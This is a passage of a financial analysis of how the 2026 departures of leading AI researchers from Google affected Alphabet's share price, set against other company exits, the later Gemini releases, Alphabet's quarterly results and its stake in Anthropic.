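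The table also gives stars a reason to choose their next employer carefully. A researcher who expects to do worse at a weaker laboratory will usually avoid one, so Jumper's move from Google to Anthropic suggests he thought Anthropic was at least as good for his work. Investors could learn less from a move to a startup with no record, and less still from a move prompted by a very generous offer, which can make up for a few years of weaker work.

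*AI Spillover is Different* uses more than 460 million job records to study what companies gain from hiring AI staff. It covers moves among 16,000 US companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive and innovated better when they hired from lean companies with few layers of management than when they hired from others. Google's staff had complained of its bureaucracy, so a typical hire from Google might bring a competitor less than a hire from a small startup. But Shazeer and Jumper are not typical hires, and the study is more about how well ordinary companies learn to use AI than about how frontier labs build it.

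### AI staff and company value

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest research to the question of AI talent and share prices. It uses about 535 million employment records to map how AI staff moved between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. It ranks the companies with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires people from other companies that score highly.

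A rise of one standard deviation in this ranking went with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (market value plus debt, minus cash) the following year, after controlling for the number of AI staff, other staff, and the company's assets and cash. Li and colleagues also matched 136 companies whose rank had jumped sharply with similar companies whose rank had not. The companies that jumped were afterwards worth about 10% more on average than their matches.

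Multiplying 2.3% by Alphabet's value would not give the cost of losing two researchers. A company's rank rises when it hires people but does not directly fall when they leave. Each move counts the same, whether the person is a Nobel laureate or a junior programmer. The data also covers only listed companies, so it would have missed a move from Google to OpenAI or Anthropic in June 2026.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rising rank may not be what makes a company more valuable, since better prospects could attract both talented staff and investors. This makes it hard to measure how much profit AI researchers create, but it matters much less to an investor reading the news about Jumper. If researchers tend to move to companies with better prospects, their moves are useful evidence about those prospects, even if the researchers add nothing to profits.

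Companies that led in hiring AI staff were also less likely to keep their lead than those that led in hiring other staff. In an average year, about 73% of the US companies in the top tenth of the AI ranking stayed there, compared with about 91% in the ranking for other staff. An investor in June therefore had some reason to think Google could lose its position, although Alphabet was still near the top of the US ranking in 2022.

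Investors may still overvalue talent. Li and colleagues found a weaker link between hiring and later earnings than between hiring and company value, and the earnings link could have been due to chance. *Trading on Talent* found a similar gap for technical skills in general. When the proportion of a company's employees with IT skills was one standard deviation higher, its market value relative to its assets was 2.2% higher, but its shares then returned 0.1 percentage points a month less than expected. At that rate, the extra value would disappear in about two years. The effect was stronger when the skill was especially popular, as AI research was in 2026. If Alphabet's share price included such a premium before the departures, part of the fall on 22 June corrected an existing overvaluation.

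## Have share prices fallen when other AI leaders left?

Alphabet's shares fell by 4% on Wednesday 5 August 2026, when four more of Google's best-known engineers left and Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind. This fall, just over six weeks after the one in June, is the closest parallel to it. Its cause is easier to identify than that of the June fall because the news came out in the middle of a trading day. Share price reactions have also been recorded at a few other companies that lost AI leaders, and these were mostly smaller after allowing for the wider market.

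### The leadership change of 5 August 2026

Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, had been at Google for 27 years. He and his longtime collaborator Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of the computing infrastructure Google still runs on, left to found a startup called Discovery Loop. Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with them. Dean and Vinyals were the last of Gemini's three leaders, all of whom left within seven weeks.

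Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over from him with the title of senior vice president, according to Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*.

Employees heard about Hassabis at the end of the working day in London, and the news about Dean broke minutes later (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). It was then about noon in New York. Alphabet's shares had been up by as much as 1.8% earlier in the day, according to a Barron's report that Mark reposted (2026, *Google DeepMind CEO and four other AI leaders step down*). They then fell as much as 5.4% below Tuesday's close (*Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits*, 2026). By 12:25 p.m. the Class C shares were down 4.08% (*Alphabet slides amid chief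 scientist departure*, 2026). They closed down 4.05% at $360.13 (*Stocks pause after record-setting rally*, 2026).

At Alphabet's mid-July share count, that is a loss of about $186 billion. State of AI's *The Great Unbundling of the AI Lab* (2026) rounds it up to "close to $200 billion".

The S&P 500 fell only 0.2% and Microsoft fell 1.1%, according to Newsday (2026), while *Stocks pause after record-setting rally* gives a fall of 1.7% for Amazon. Alphabet fell 3.8 percentage points more than expected from the S&P 500's move, using the same beta of 1.22 as for June, and 2.6 points more than the average of Amazon and Microsoft. SpaceX also fell 13.6% that day, which CommBank's *Dow closes at record high as SpaceX and AMD drag Nasdaq lower* (2026) attributes to concern about how long it could keep up its spending on AI. Alphabet's stake in SpaceX would have lost about $9 billion after tax,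 accounting for 0.2 percentage points of Alphabet's fall. That leaves a loss of roughly $110 billion to $170 billion to attribute to the news from Google.

The timing makes this estimate more trustworthy than the one for June, when investors were reacting to a long weekend's news all at once. Alphabet's ordinary noise is about 1.5% a day. If its variance is spread evenly over the thirteen half-hours of a US trading session, the noise is about 0.4% per half-hour, and a sudden fall of 4% is around ten times that. SpaceX had published its results on Tuesday evening, so they don't explain why Alphabet's shares dropped at midday on Wednesday.

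### Did it matter that the exits were friendly?

Google presented the departures as amicable. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Dean wanted "to try something new" and that Google would be the startup's cloud partner and a founding investor. Google was to supply computing power for at least the first year, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the funding round, and several others, including Alphabet, also invested, according to the startup's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2026).

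The founders gave a mild explanation for leaving. Ghemawat said they wanted to build "differently than how things are built at Google right now", because Google had designed its systems for search, advertising and apps with huge numbers of users. Discovery Loop intends to automate whole experiments, first in machine learning and later in fields such as drug discovery and clean energy. Dean said he had begun planning it five weeks earlier, which would be around 1 July. Google had just missed its June target for releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro, though the timing may be a coincidence.

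An investment in Discovery Loop could recover only a little of what shareholders lost. If Alphabet owned 10% of the startup, the startup would have to be worth $1.1 trillion to make up for even the low estimate of the loss, $110 billion.

None of the four joined OpenAI or Anthropic, so their departures are weaker evidence than John Jumper's that Google's models were falling behind. They also left together for the same startup, so their departures are not four separate signs of trouble at Google.

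Yet Alphabet fell further behind its peers in August than it had in June. The direct loss may have been larger, since a group that had worked together for years left together. All three of the people who had led Gemini were also now gone from Google. Investors who had dismissed the June exits as two personal decisions may have changed their minds when Dean and Vinyals left too.

### A new head for the laboratory

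August is a less clean test of how departures affect a share price because Hassabis also changed roles. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson said the two announcements were not connected. But they came within minutes of each other, so we can't separate the effect of losing four engineers from that of changing the person in charge.

It is unclear whether the change at the top was bad news for shareholders. A source told Cai that senior people in Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu and expected him to make Gemini more useful as a product. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, thought Google needed to catch up in coding but that Hassabis cared more about other kinds of research. If investors agreed with them, the new appointment would have raised the share price slightly, and the four exits must have lowered it by more than the total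 suggests. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research thought Google had replaced a scientist with someone who is a better manager than researcher. He took this as a sign that Gemini had matured, but also said Alphabet's most disruptive ideas might now come from outside its main AI business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

Martin Peers of The Information thought the whole announcement "doesn't mean much". Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory from day to day, Peers wrote, and people inside Google said Dean had become less central to Gemini. Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* later supported the point about Kavukcuoglu, citing five people who said he had taken over model development more than a year before. Most investors probably didn't know this at noon on 5 August, and they may have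 sold because they overestimated the change.

Barton Crockett, an analyst at Rosenblatt, called the sell-off "a bit of a nervous reaction" and said frontier models were only part of Alphabet's story, according to Kavout's *Alphabet's 4% Drop Masks AI Momentum Amidst Strategic Leadership Shift*. In *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, Albergotti (2026) put Google's best models six months behind in coding and thought the company might never lead again, but that this probably didn't matter. But Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expected the loss of the four to "leave a mark for some time". Counterpoint Research's *Google AI strategy is in its own discovery loop* judged the reorganisation "Late, but not too late" and called Gemini 4 its first real test.

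If investors had sold only out of nervousness, some buyers might have stepped in that afternoon. But Alphabet's recovery from its low was over by 12:25, and the price rose only nine cents in the next three and a half hours. One afternoon is too short to settle whether Crockett was right, though the small rise does mean that investors who had read the memos and the first analysis were not in a hurry to buy.

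In August, Alphabet's investors reacted to a resignation within minutes, which they had arguably never clearly done before. This also makes it more believable that the June departures contributed to that month's fall, because it is evidence that people who trade Alphabet shares care about such news. It doesn't show how much of the fall came from the departures.

### Departures at other companies

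The table compares August with three cases at other companies and one earlier case at Alphabet. Several of the price moves cover only part of a trading day, so they are less exact than Alphabet's closing figures.

| Who left | Role | Destination | Share price move | Market that day | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean and three others, August 2026 | Chief scientist and senior engineers, Google | Their own startup | Alphabet −4.1% | S&P 500 −0.2% | Hassabis's new role; SpaceX's fall |
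| Lin Junyang, March 2026 | Technical head of Qwen, Alibaba | Not announced | Alibaba −4% to −5.1% during the day | Hong Kong −2.8% to −3% | Iran war; another Qwen resignation |
| Yann LeCun, November 2025 | Chief AI scientist, Meta | His own startup | Meta −1.5% before trading opened | Large technology shares fell | Worry about Meta's spending |
| Sam Altman, November 2023 | Chief executive, OpenAI | Microsoft, briefly | Microsoft about +2% by early afternoon | US shares rose | OpenAI staff threatened to follow |
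| Larry Page and Sergey Brin, December 2019 | Chief executive and president, Alphabet | None | Alphabet +0.5% in evening trading | Exchange closed | Sundar Pichai took over |

**Lin Junyang.** Lin led the development of Qwen, the AI models of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he resigned on 4 March 2026 without saying why, where he was going or who would replace him. Yu Bowen, who ran a later stage of the models' training, resigned the same day, and a third senior researcher, Hui Binyuan, had left in January, Pan and Chen reported. Qwen's app had grown from 31 million monthly users in January to 203 million in February, according to The Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI division head becomes latest exec to leave this year*.

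Alibaba was down 4% that afternoon, and the Hong Kong market was down 2.8% because of the war in Iran. ABC.AZ (2026), an Azerbaijani news site, later reported that Alibaba had fallen 5.1% and the market almost 3%. Alibaba did about one to two percentage points worse than the market, similar to Alphabet's gap with its peers in June. Lin's exit may not explain all of that difference. If Alibaba's shares typically moved 1.4 times as much as the market, a 2.8% market fall would by itself lower them by 3.9%.

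**Yann LeCun.** LeCun's exit from Meta resembles Dean's most closely, because he also left to start a company that his employer planned to work with (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). Meta's shares slipped 1.5% before the market opened on 11 November 2025, when news of his plans came out (Çelebi, *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans exit to launch world-model startup*, 2025). Traders Union's *Meta shares slide to $627 as LeCun exit deepens investor concerns* links that day's decline to his exit, but also mentions a broader sell-off in large technology shares.

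*Why Is Meta's Yann LeCun In The Spotlight Today?* (Kumaresan, 2025) noted that Meta's shares had fallen more than 12% two weeks earlier, after the company raised its forecast for capital expenditure. Meta's investors seem to have worried far more about spending plans than about losing a famous scientist. Alphabet's shares also fell further in July 2026, when it raised its spending forecast, than after either set of departures. Meta's shareholders stayed calmer than Alphabet's, perhaps because LeCun ran a research laboratory, whereas Dean and Vinyals had led work on the models that Google sells.

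**Sam Altman.** Altman's case shows how shares moved at the company gaining a leader. OpenAI's board dismissed him on a Friday in November 2023, and by Monday Microsoft had announced that he would lead a new AI team there, joined by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Most of OpenAI's staff seemed ready to follow. Microsoft gained $63 billion in market value by early Monday afternoon, according to Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. Microsoft was worth about $2.75 trillion then, so this was a rise of a little over 2%.

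Some of the gain probably came from relief, since Microsoft had a large investment in OpenAI and shareholders had spent the weekend wondering what would happen to it. Technology shares were rising anyway, and Nvidia also reached a record high, CNBC reported. Altman soon returned to OpenAI.

Still, the amount is a useful comparison, because investors were pricing in the possible arrival of most of a leading AI laboratory, which a planned sale of employees' shares had valued at $86 billion. Alphabet lost more than that in August 2026, after four engineers left and a manager changed. AI companies had become far more valuable in the meantime, so the two sums aren't strictly comparable. But the future work of four people seems unlikely to account for so large a loss. It is more likely that investors had changed their minds about Google as a whole.

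### The departures nobody remembers

Page and Brin, who founded Google, gave up running Alphabet on 3 December 2019. Dan Ives, the Wedbush analyst who later called Jumper's exit a big loss, said the timing would raise questions about the company's strategy. Fortune (2019) reported that the shares rose by half a percent that evening. The founders still controlled the company through their Class B shares, which limited the change, but few people at Google were more prominent. Shazeer's exit also had almost no visible effect on the shares in the one trading day before Jumper's announcement.

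Cases like these rarely appear in articles about talent and share prices, because journalists have no price move to explain when someone important leaves and the shares stay still.

This effect can be large. If 200 prominent researchers left listed companies and none of their exits affected the share price, ordinary noise of 1.5% a day would still make about ten of the companies fall at least 2.5% further than expected on the day of the news. Someone who collected only those ten would find an average abnormal fall of about 3% and might wrongly conclude that losing a star researcher costs a company 3% of its value.

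Choosing the people before looking at the prices would make a fairer test. The sample could be everyone who wrote the Transformer paper, or every technical leader of a major AI model, with the change in the employer's share price on the day each departure became public. Hui Binyuan's departure from Qwen in January 2026 would count as much as Lin's in March. The sample would still leave out many of the best researchers, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares for most of this period. For example, Barret Zoph left OpenAI in the same week that Shazeer left Google, but OpenAI had no public share price to show how investors reacted.

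Most of the cases in the table are there because somebody reported a price move, so the average effect of losing an AI leader is probably smaller than the table suggests. The August case is harder to dismiss as chance than the others, because the shares fell within minutes of the news.

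## Did later events support the investors' reading?

Alphabet's shares fell by about another 17% between the close on 22 June 2026 and early December. But much of that fall followed weak advertising results in October, which had no obvious connection with Noam Shazeer or John Jumper. Google did keep losing researchers over the summer, and its next top Gemini model was late. By the end of November, its newer models had caught up enough to help lift the shares by about 7% in a day.

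### Who else left

Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed him to Anthropic, and the two remaining leaders of Gemini left in August to found a startup. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, tried to measure the movement of people whose moves didn't make the news. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results.

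Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, on 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, and left out managers, executives, interns and people in non-technical jobs. For each company it compared the number of people arriving with the number leaving:

| Laboratory | Period | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April–June 2023 | about 12 |
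| Google DeepMind | July–September 2026 | about 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

DeepMind was still growing, but it had become much worse at gaining people than the two labs that hired Shazeer and Jumper. This fits Gil Luria's worry in June that Google was losing the war for talent.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Google. The other labs' figures cover the whole of 2025, while DeepMind's latest figure covers only part of a summer when unusually many people were leaving. Public information also misses some staff. And Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, so if Zeki counted people who moved in the merger as arrivals, the starting ratio is too high.

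The ratio also tends to fall as a laboratory grows. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers loses 5% of them a year, or 50 people, and hires 600, its ratio is 12 to 1. If it later has 3,000 researchers, loses 5% of them, or 150 people, and hires 300, its ratio is 2 to 1, even though its researchers are no more likely to leave. Google's claim that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier could therefore be true even if Zeki's figures are right.

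Where people went is better evidence. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. An investor would expect Anthropic to come first if researchers thought it was ahead. But the moves to Meta are hard to explain that way, since few people thought Meta was leading in AI. They are also hard to explain by pre-IPO equity, because Meta had been publicly traded for years. The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan gave reasons for the exits including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in AI, low morale and the attraction of pre-IPO stock.

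Nolan also reports a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Those percentages don't show that the number of specialists fell, because the two groups differ in size. If 100 people leave and 200 join, about 19 specialists go and 31 arrive. DeepMind probably ended the year with more of these specialists than it started with, although the newcomers may contribute less than a smaller number of people who had already trained several versions of Gemini.

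Zeki's figures are evidence against the idea that Google had given up on science, since they show DeepMind gaining expertise in machine learning for science and in robotics. Thirteen of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors had left, but the paper came out in 2021, so the losses average about 11% a year. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, links the wider decline to stricter rules on publishing research. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that DeepMind was holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

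It is too early to say whether the exits will slow now that one of the labs, Anthropic, has gone public. Its shares began trading only on 19 November, and until then researchers could still move there for pre-IPO equity.

### Gemini from June to December

A month after the fall, Gemini 3.5 Pro was already late, and Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it was "currently in testing". The company had released two smaller models the day before. It had also started pre-training Gemini 4. (Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.) Investors who sold in June because they expected Gemini to disappoint were right, at least for the summer.

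The autumn went much better for Google. It launched Gemini 4 Argon in October and announced the more powerful Carbon two weeks later, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Carbon is meant for difficult coding, scientific research and other demanding work, and dpa-AFX's *Alphabet Rolls Out Gemini 4 Carbon For Complex AI Tasks* (2026) reported that it began to reach users around 10 November. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) lists two more models from that month, Neon, which can process spreadsheets, PDFs and images, and Hydrogen. Google released these four versions in about 50 days, which makes it hard to describe the company as too cautious, at least when its position is under threat.

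However, Google had not regained the lead. On 30 November, *谷歌-A盘前涨1.74% 连发“王炸”大模型* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, described Gemini 4 as a strong challenger to Anthropic, which was still ahead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first that month. Google had clearly improved on its June rankings by December, when the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

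Shazeer may have helped to design Gemini 4, so this recovery doesn't really show that Google didn't need him. Engineers choose a model's basic architecture before pre-training begins. Google announced that pre-training had started on 22 July, about five weeks after Shazeer said he was leaving, when Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals were still there. Any damage to Google's models from losing all three is more likely to appear in the generation after Gemini 4.

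According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from using AI in its own research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

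If computing power explains most of the improvement, Alphabet can make up for some lost talent by buying more chips, which is roughly what Morningstar assumed in June. "Organisational investment" is a vaguer term that could include Koray Kavukcuoglu's promotion to head of DeepMind in August. A steady index also gives no sign that the June exits slowed the laboratory, but four months is probably too short for a slowdown to show.

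Kavukcuoglu gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in Google's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu, as head of a laboratory with new models to promote, may have been more enthusiastic than its researchers. *Vom Modell zum Mitentwickler* (2026), a German article, adds that Google hoped its better models would win back lost users.

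If AI can do a growing part of the research, any one researcher should matter less to Google. But Anthropic and OpenAI have similar AI, and people who are good at directing it could become more valuable.

### Two quarters of results

Alphabet's total revenue grew slightly faster in the third quarter than in the second, but growth sped up in one of its two main businesses and slowed in the other. Pichai gave the second-quarter growth rates in July. The third-quarter rates come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), except YouTube's, which comes from Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026).

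| Business | Growth, April–June | Growth, July–September | Revenue, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other | 17% | 12% | $63.4 billion |
| YouTube advertising | 13% | 9% | $11.2 billion |
| Google Cloud | 82% | 103% | $30.7 billion |
| Alphabet as a whole | 24% | 25% | $127.6 billion |

As Morningstar's argument predicted, Cloud and Search did well in the second quarter while Gemini 3.5 Pro was late and competitors had better models. Cloud revenue had reached $24.8 billion (Alphabet, 2026), and it grew by almost $6 billion in the following three months. Cloud's operating profit more than tripled over the year, to $11.1 billion.

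But strong Cloud sales don't mean that customers preferred Gemini. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic alone has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the services it pays for. Spread evenly, that would be about $4 billion a quarter. Some of Cloud's growth therefore comes from the success of Anthropic, which hired Jumper.

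Search's growth had slowed. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) shows that paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months of the year, so they must have grown about 12% or 13% in the first half. Advertisers also paid 4% more per click. Together, these increases give revenue growth of about 12%, which matches Search's figure. If Search had kept growing at 17%, it would have earned nearly $3 billion more in the quarter.

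Profit fell for a different reason. Net income dropped 24% to $26.5 billion, mainly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on shares it owned in other companies, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier. Operating income, which excludes those gains and losses, rose 30%.

### The fall of 29 October

Alphabet published these results after the exchange closed on Wednesday 28 October, and the shares fell more than 10% that evening. The next day the Class A shares closed 12.6% lower, their worst day since they began trading in 2004, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

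EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) gives a closing price of $283.82, which implies a fall of about $41 a share. At the mid-July share count, that is a loss of about $500 billion in market value, more than twice the loss on 22 June. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) gives a similar figure. Press estimates again varied with the time of day, from $511 billion at 9:35 a.m. to $480 billion at 1:30 p.m. Only Nvidia had ever lost more in a day, according to Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026), which mistakenly gives Alphabet's loss as half a billion dollars.

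The cause of this fall is much easier to identify than in June. The S&P 500 fell only 0.3%, and four out of five of its companies rose. Using the same beta of 1.22, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −12.3%, roughly eight times its usual daily noise. The shares began to fall as soon as investors could read the results.

Those results were not terrible. Revenue missed the average forecast by only 0.3%, or about $400 million. Earnings were $2.12 a share, against forecasts of about $3.01, but the loss on investments accounted for 55 cents of the gap. Investors seem to have worried more about later years. In the textbook formula for valuing shares, with a required return of 9%, cutting expected growth from 4% to 3.3% a year lowers the price by 12.6%.

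Investors had two main reasons to expect less growth. One was AI Mode, which answers Google searches in the style of a chatbot. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that AI Mode was earning less from advertising and holding back Search's growth, but Google did not say by how much. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) attributes the fall in its headline to AI search that "struggles to make money". Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told Marketplace that people who rely on AI answers don't click on ads, and that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because a competitor would otherwise do it.

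The other worry was spending. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion. Free cash flow was therefore negative $9.1 billion, compared with negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, said that capital expenditure would rise significantly again in 2027. Rijo found that Alphabet also listed $1.08 trillion of future commitments in its quarterly filing.

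None of these accounts mentions Shazeer, Jumper or any other departure. Pichai said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and the Gemini app had just reached a billion users, so a lack of talent doesn't seem to have driven people away from Google by weakening its models. But the company was earning less from each AI search than from an ordinary one. Better researchers might even widen that gap for a while, because people have less reason to click on an advertisement when the AI gives them a better answer.

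The departures may still have made investors less willing to accept the spending, as they may have in June. But David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, who had blamed June's fall mostly on the wider sell-off, thought Google's position in AI had improved. He told Huamani that Alphabet "was viewed as behind in the AI race not long ago" and could now start to take the lead from Microsoft. "The problem is everything else," he said, meaning mainly Search.

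Tom Davenport, who studies AI at Babson College, called the October fall an overreaction. He thought Google would work out how to make money from AI answers and that its search revenue put it in a much better position than Anthropic or OpenAI. If he is right, the fall is weak evidence about Google's long-term value, as it is about its researchers.

### The shares from June to December

Investors who kept their shares through June had recovered their loss by early August. The Class C shares closed at about $375 on 4 August, 2% above their price before Jumper's announcement. Dean's exit, a weak September and the October results followed. The table shows how each price changed from the 22 June close of the same share class.

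| Date | Price | Change since 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| Close, 22 June (Class A) | $349.68 | – |
| Around 22 July (Class A) | $347.15 | −1% |
| Close, 4 August (Class C) | about $375 | +8% |
| Midday, 4 September (Class A) | $338.46 | −3% |
| Close, 28 October (Class A) | about $325 | −7% |
| Close, 29 October (Class A) | $283.82 | −19% |
| Early on 20 November (Class A) | $272.17 | −22% |
| November low | $238.05 | −32% |
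| Close, 27 November (Class A) | about $275 | −21% |
| Close, 30 November | about $294 | −16% |

The September price comes from Jones's *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Down 1.2%* (2026). After the October fall, the shares recovered to about $300 (*Alphabet Aktie*, 2026), then dropped again. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 6.08% to $272.17* (2026) covers the 24 hours to early morning on 20 November, which included Anthropic's first day on the stock exchange.

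*Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026) gives the November low as $238.05, which the shares probably reached in the week after that. They were then 41% below their record close in May. Before trading began on Monday 30 November, they had recovered to about $275, the 15% rise in the article's title.

Alphabet's shares rose about 7% that Monday. *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) attributes the rise to Google's progress in the AI race. Google's new models and Kavukcuoglu's interview were both in the news, but *Wall Street Schluss* (2026) reports that AI and technology shares were rising generally, so Gemini can't account for the whole rise. The rise was worth about $235 billion, slightly more than Alphabet had lost on 22 June.

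If investors will add even half that amount to Alphabet's market value because Gemini looks better, it is more plausible that they cut $55 billion or more in June because Gemini looked worse. That would also weaken Morningstar's view that Alphabet depends little on how good its models are.

On Wednesday 2 December the Class C shares fell 2.7%, to around $290, the latest change available. dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) attributed the fall to new plans for AI spending, a worry that had also hurt the shares in July and October.

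### Alphabet's stake in Anthropic

Jumper joined Anthropic, a competitor that Alphabet partly owned. After Anthropic's public offering in November, Google held 13.4% of the company's shares, Lichtenberg reports. Those 1.77 billion shares were worth about $147 billion at the offer price of $83. Google had invested about $23 billion before the offering and bought another $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside it, so its paper gain was about $114 billion.

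Google's stake in Anthropic has since become more valuable. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price the stake is worth about $213 billion, which is about 6% of Alphabet's market value and nearly as much as the market value Alphabet lost on 22 June.

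Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so an investor who sold Alphabet because Anthropic was winning also sold part of Anthropic. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, a figure that presumably includes options and other shares not yet issued, and Google's $147 billion stake is about a tenth of that. If Jumper's work added $10 billion to Anthropic's value, Alphabet would gain roughly $1 billion. If his departure cost Google $10 billion, that gain would offset only a tenth of the loss.

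Alphabet also keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through Google's cloud service. But its shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so it can't direct the company. Neither the fees nor the shares offset the loss of Shazeer, who went to OpenAI.

The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day. This added about $25 billion to the value of Google's stake, but Alphabet's 6% fall in the same 24 hours reduced its market value by more than $200 billion. The offering may not have protected Alphabet's share price because investors had long known about the stake and Alphabet had already recorded most of its gain on it.

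### Why the later price doesn't settle the argument

An investor who sold in June because they expected Gemini to fall behind after the departures would have avoided a 17% loss by December. But the shares fell mostly because Search advertising slowed and Alphabet spent more than investors liked. Gemini had improved by then, so the investor's reason for selling was mostly wrong, at least so far.

The date of the comparison also matters. On 4 August the shares were above their price before Jumper's announcement, and the investors who sold in June seemed to have panicked. By the November low those sellers seemed to have been very clever, although their reasoning in June was the same in either case.

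Interest rates show how much else can move a price over a few months. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.51% on 22 June to 4.94% on 29 October. If investors raised their required return on Alphabet by the same amount, from 9% to 9.43%, the textbook formula would lower the price by 8%, whatever they thought of Google's researchers. (The S&P 500 still set a record in October, so higher rates can't be the whole explanation.)

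Ordinary daily movements in the share price also add up. The standard deviation of Alphabet's daily returns in June was about 1.9%, and there were 114 trading days from 23 June to 2 December. If each day's movement is independent, the standard deviation for the whole period is 1.9% multiplied by the square root of 114, or about 20%, so a fall of 17% is within the normal range. The departures probably cost Alphabet between 1% and 2.5% of its value, which is far too little to detect in a movement of that size.

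A later rise in the share price is no better as a test, because investors in June were judging probabilities. In the invented example of two exits, the price settled at 88.75 because investors saw a 44% chance that Google was a leader. When the truth comes out, the price rises to 100 if Google is a leader and falls to 80 if it isn't. Neither move would show that 88.75 was the wrong price in June, because investors had thought both outcomes were reasonably likely.
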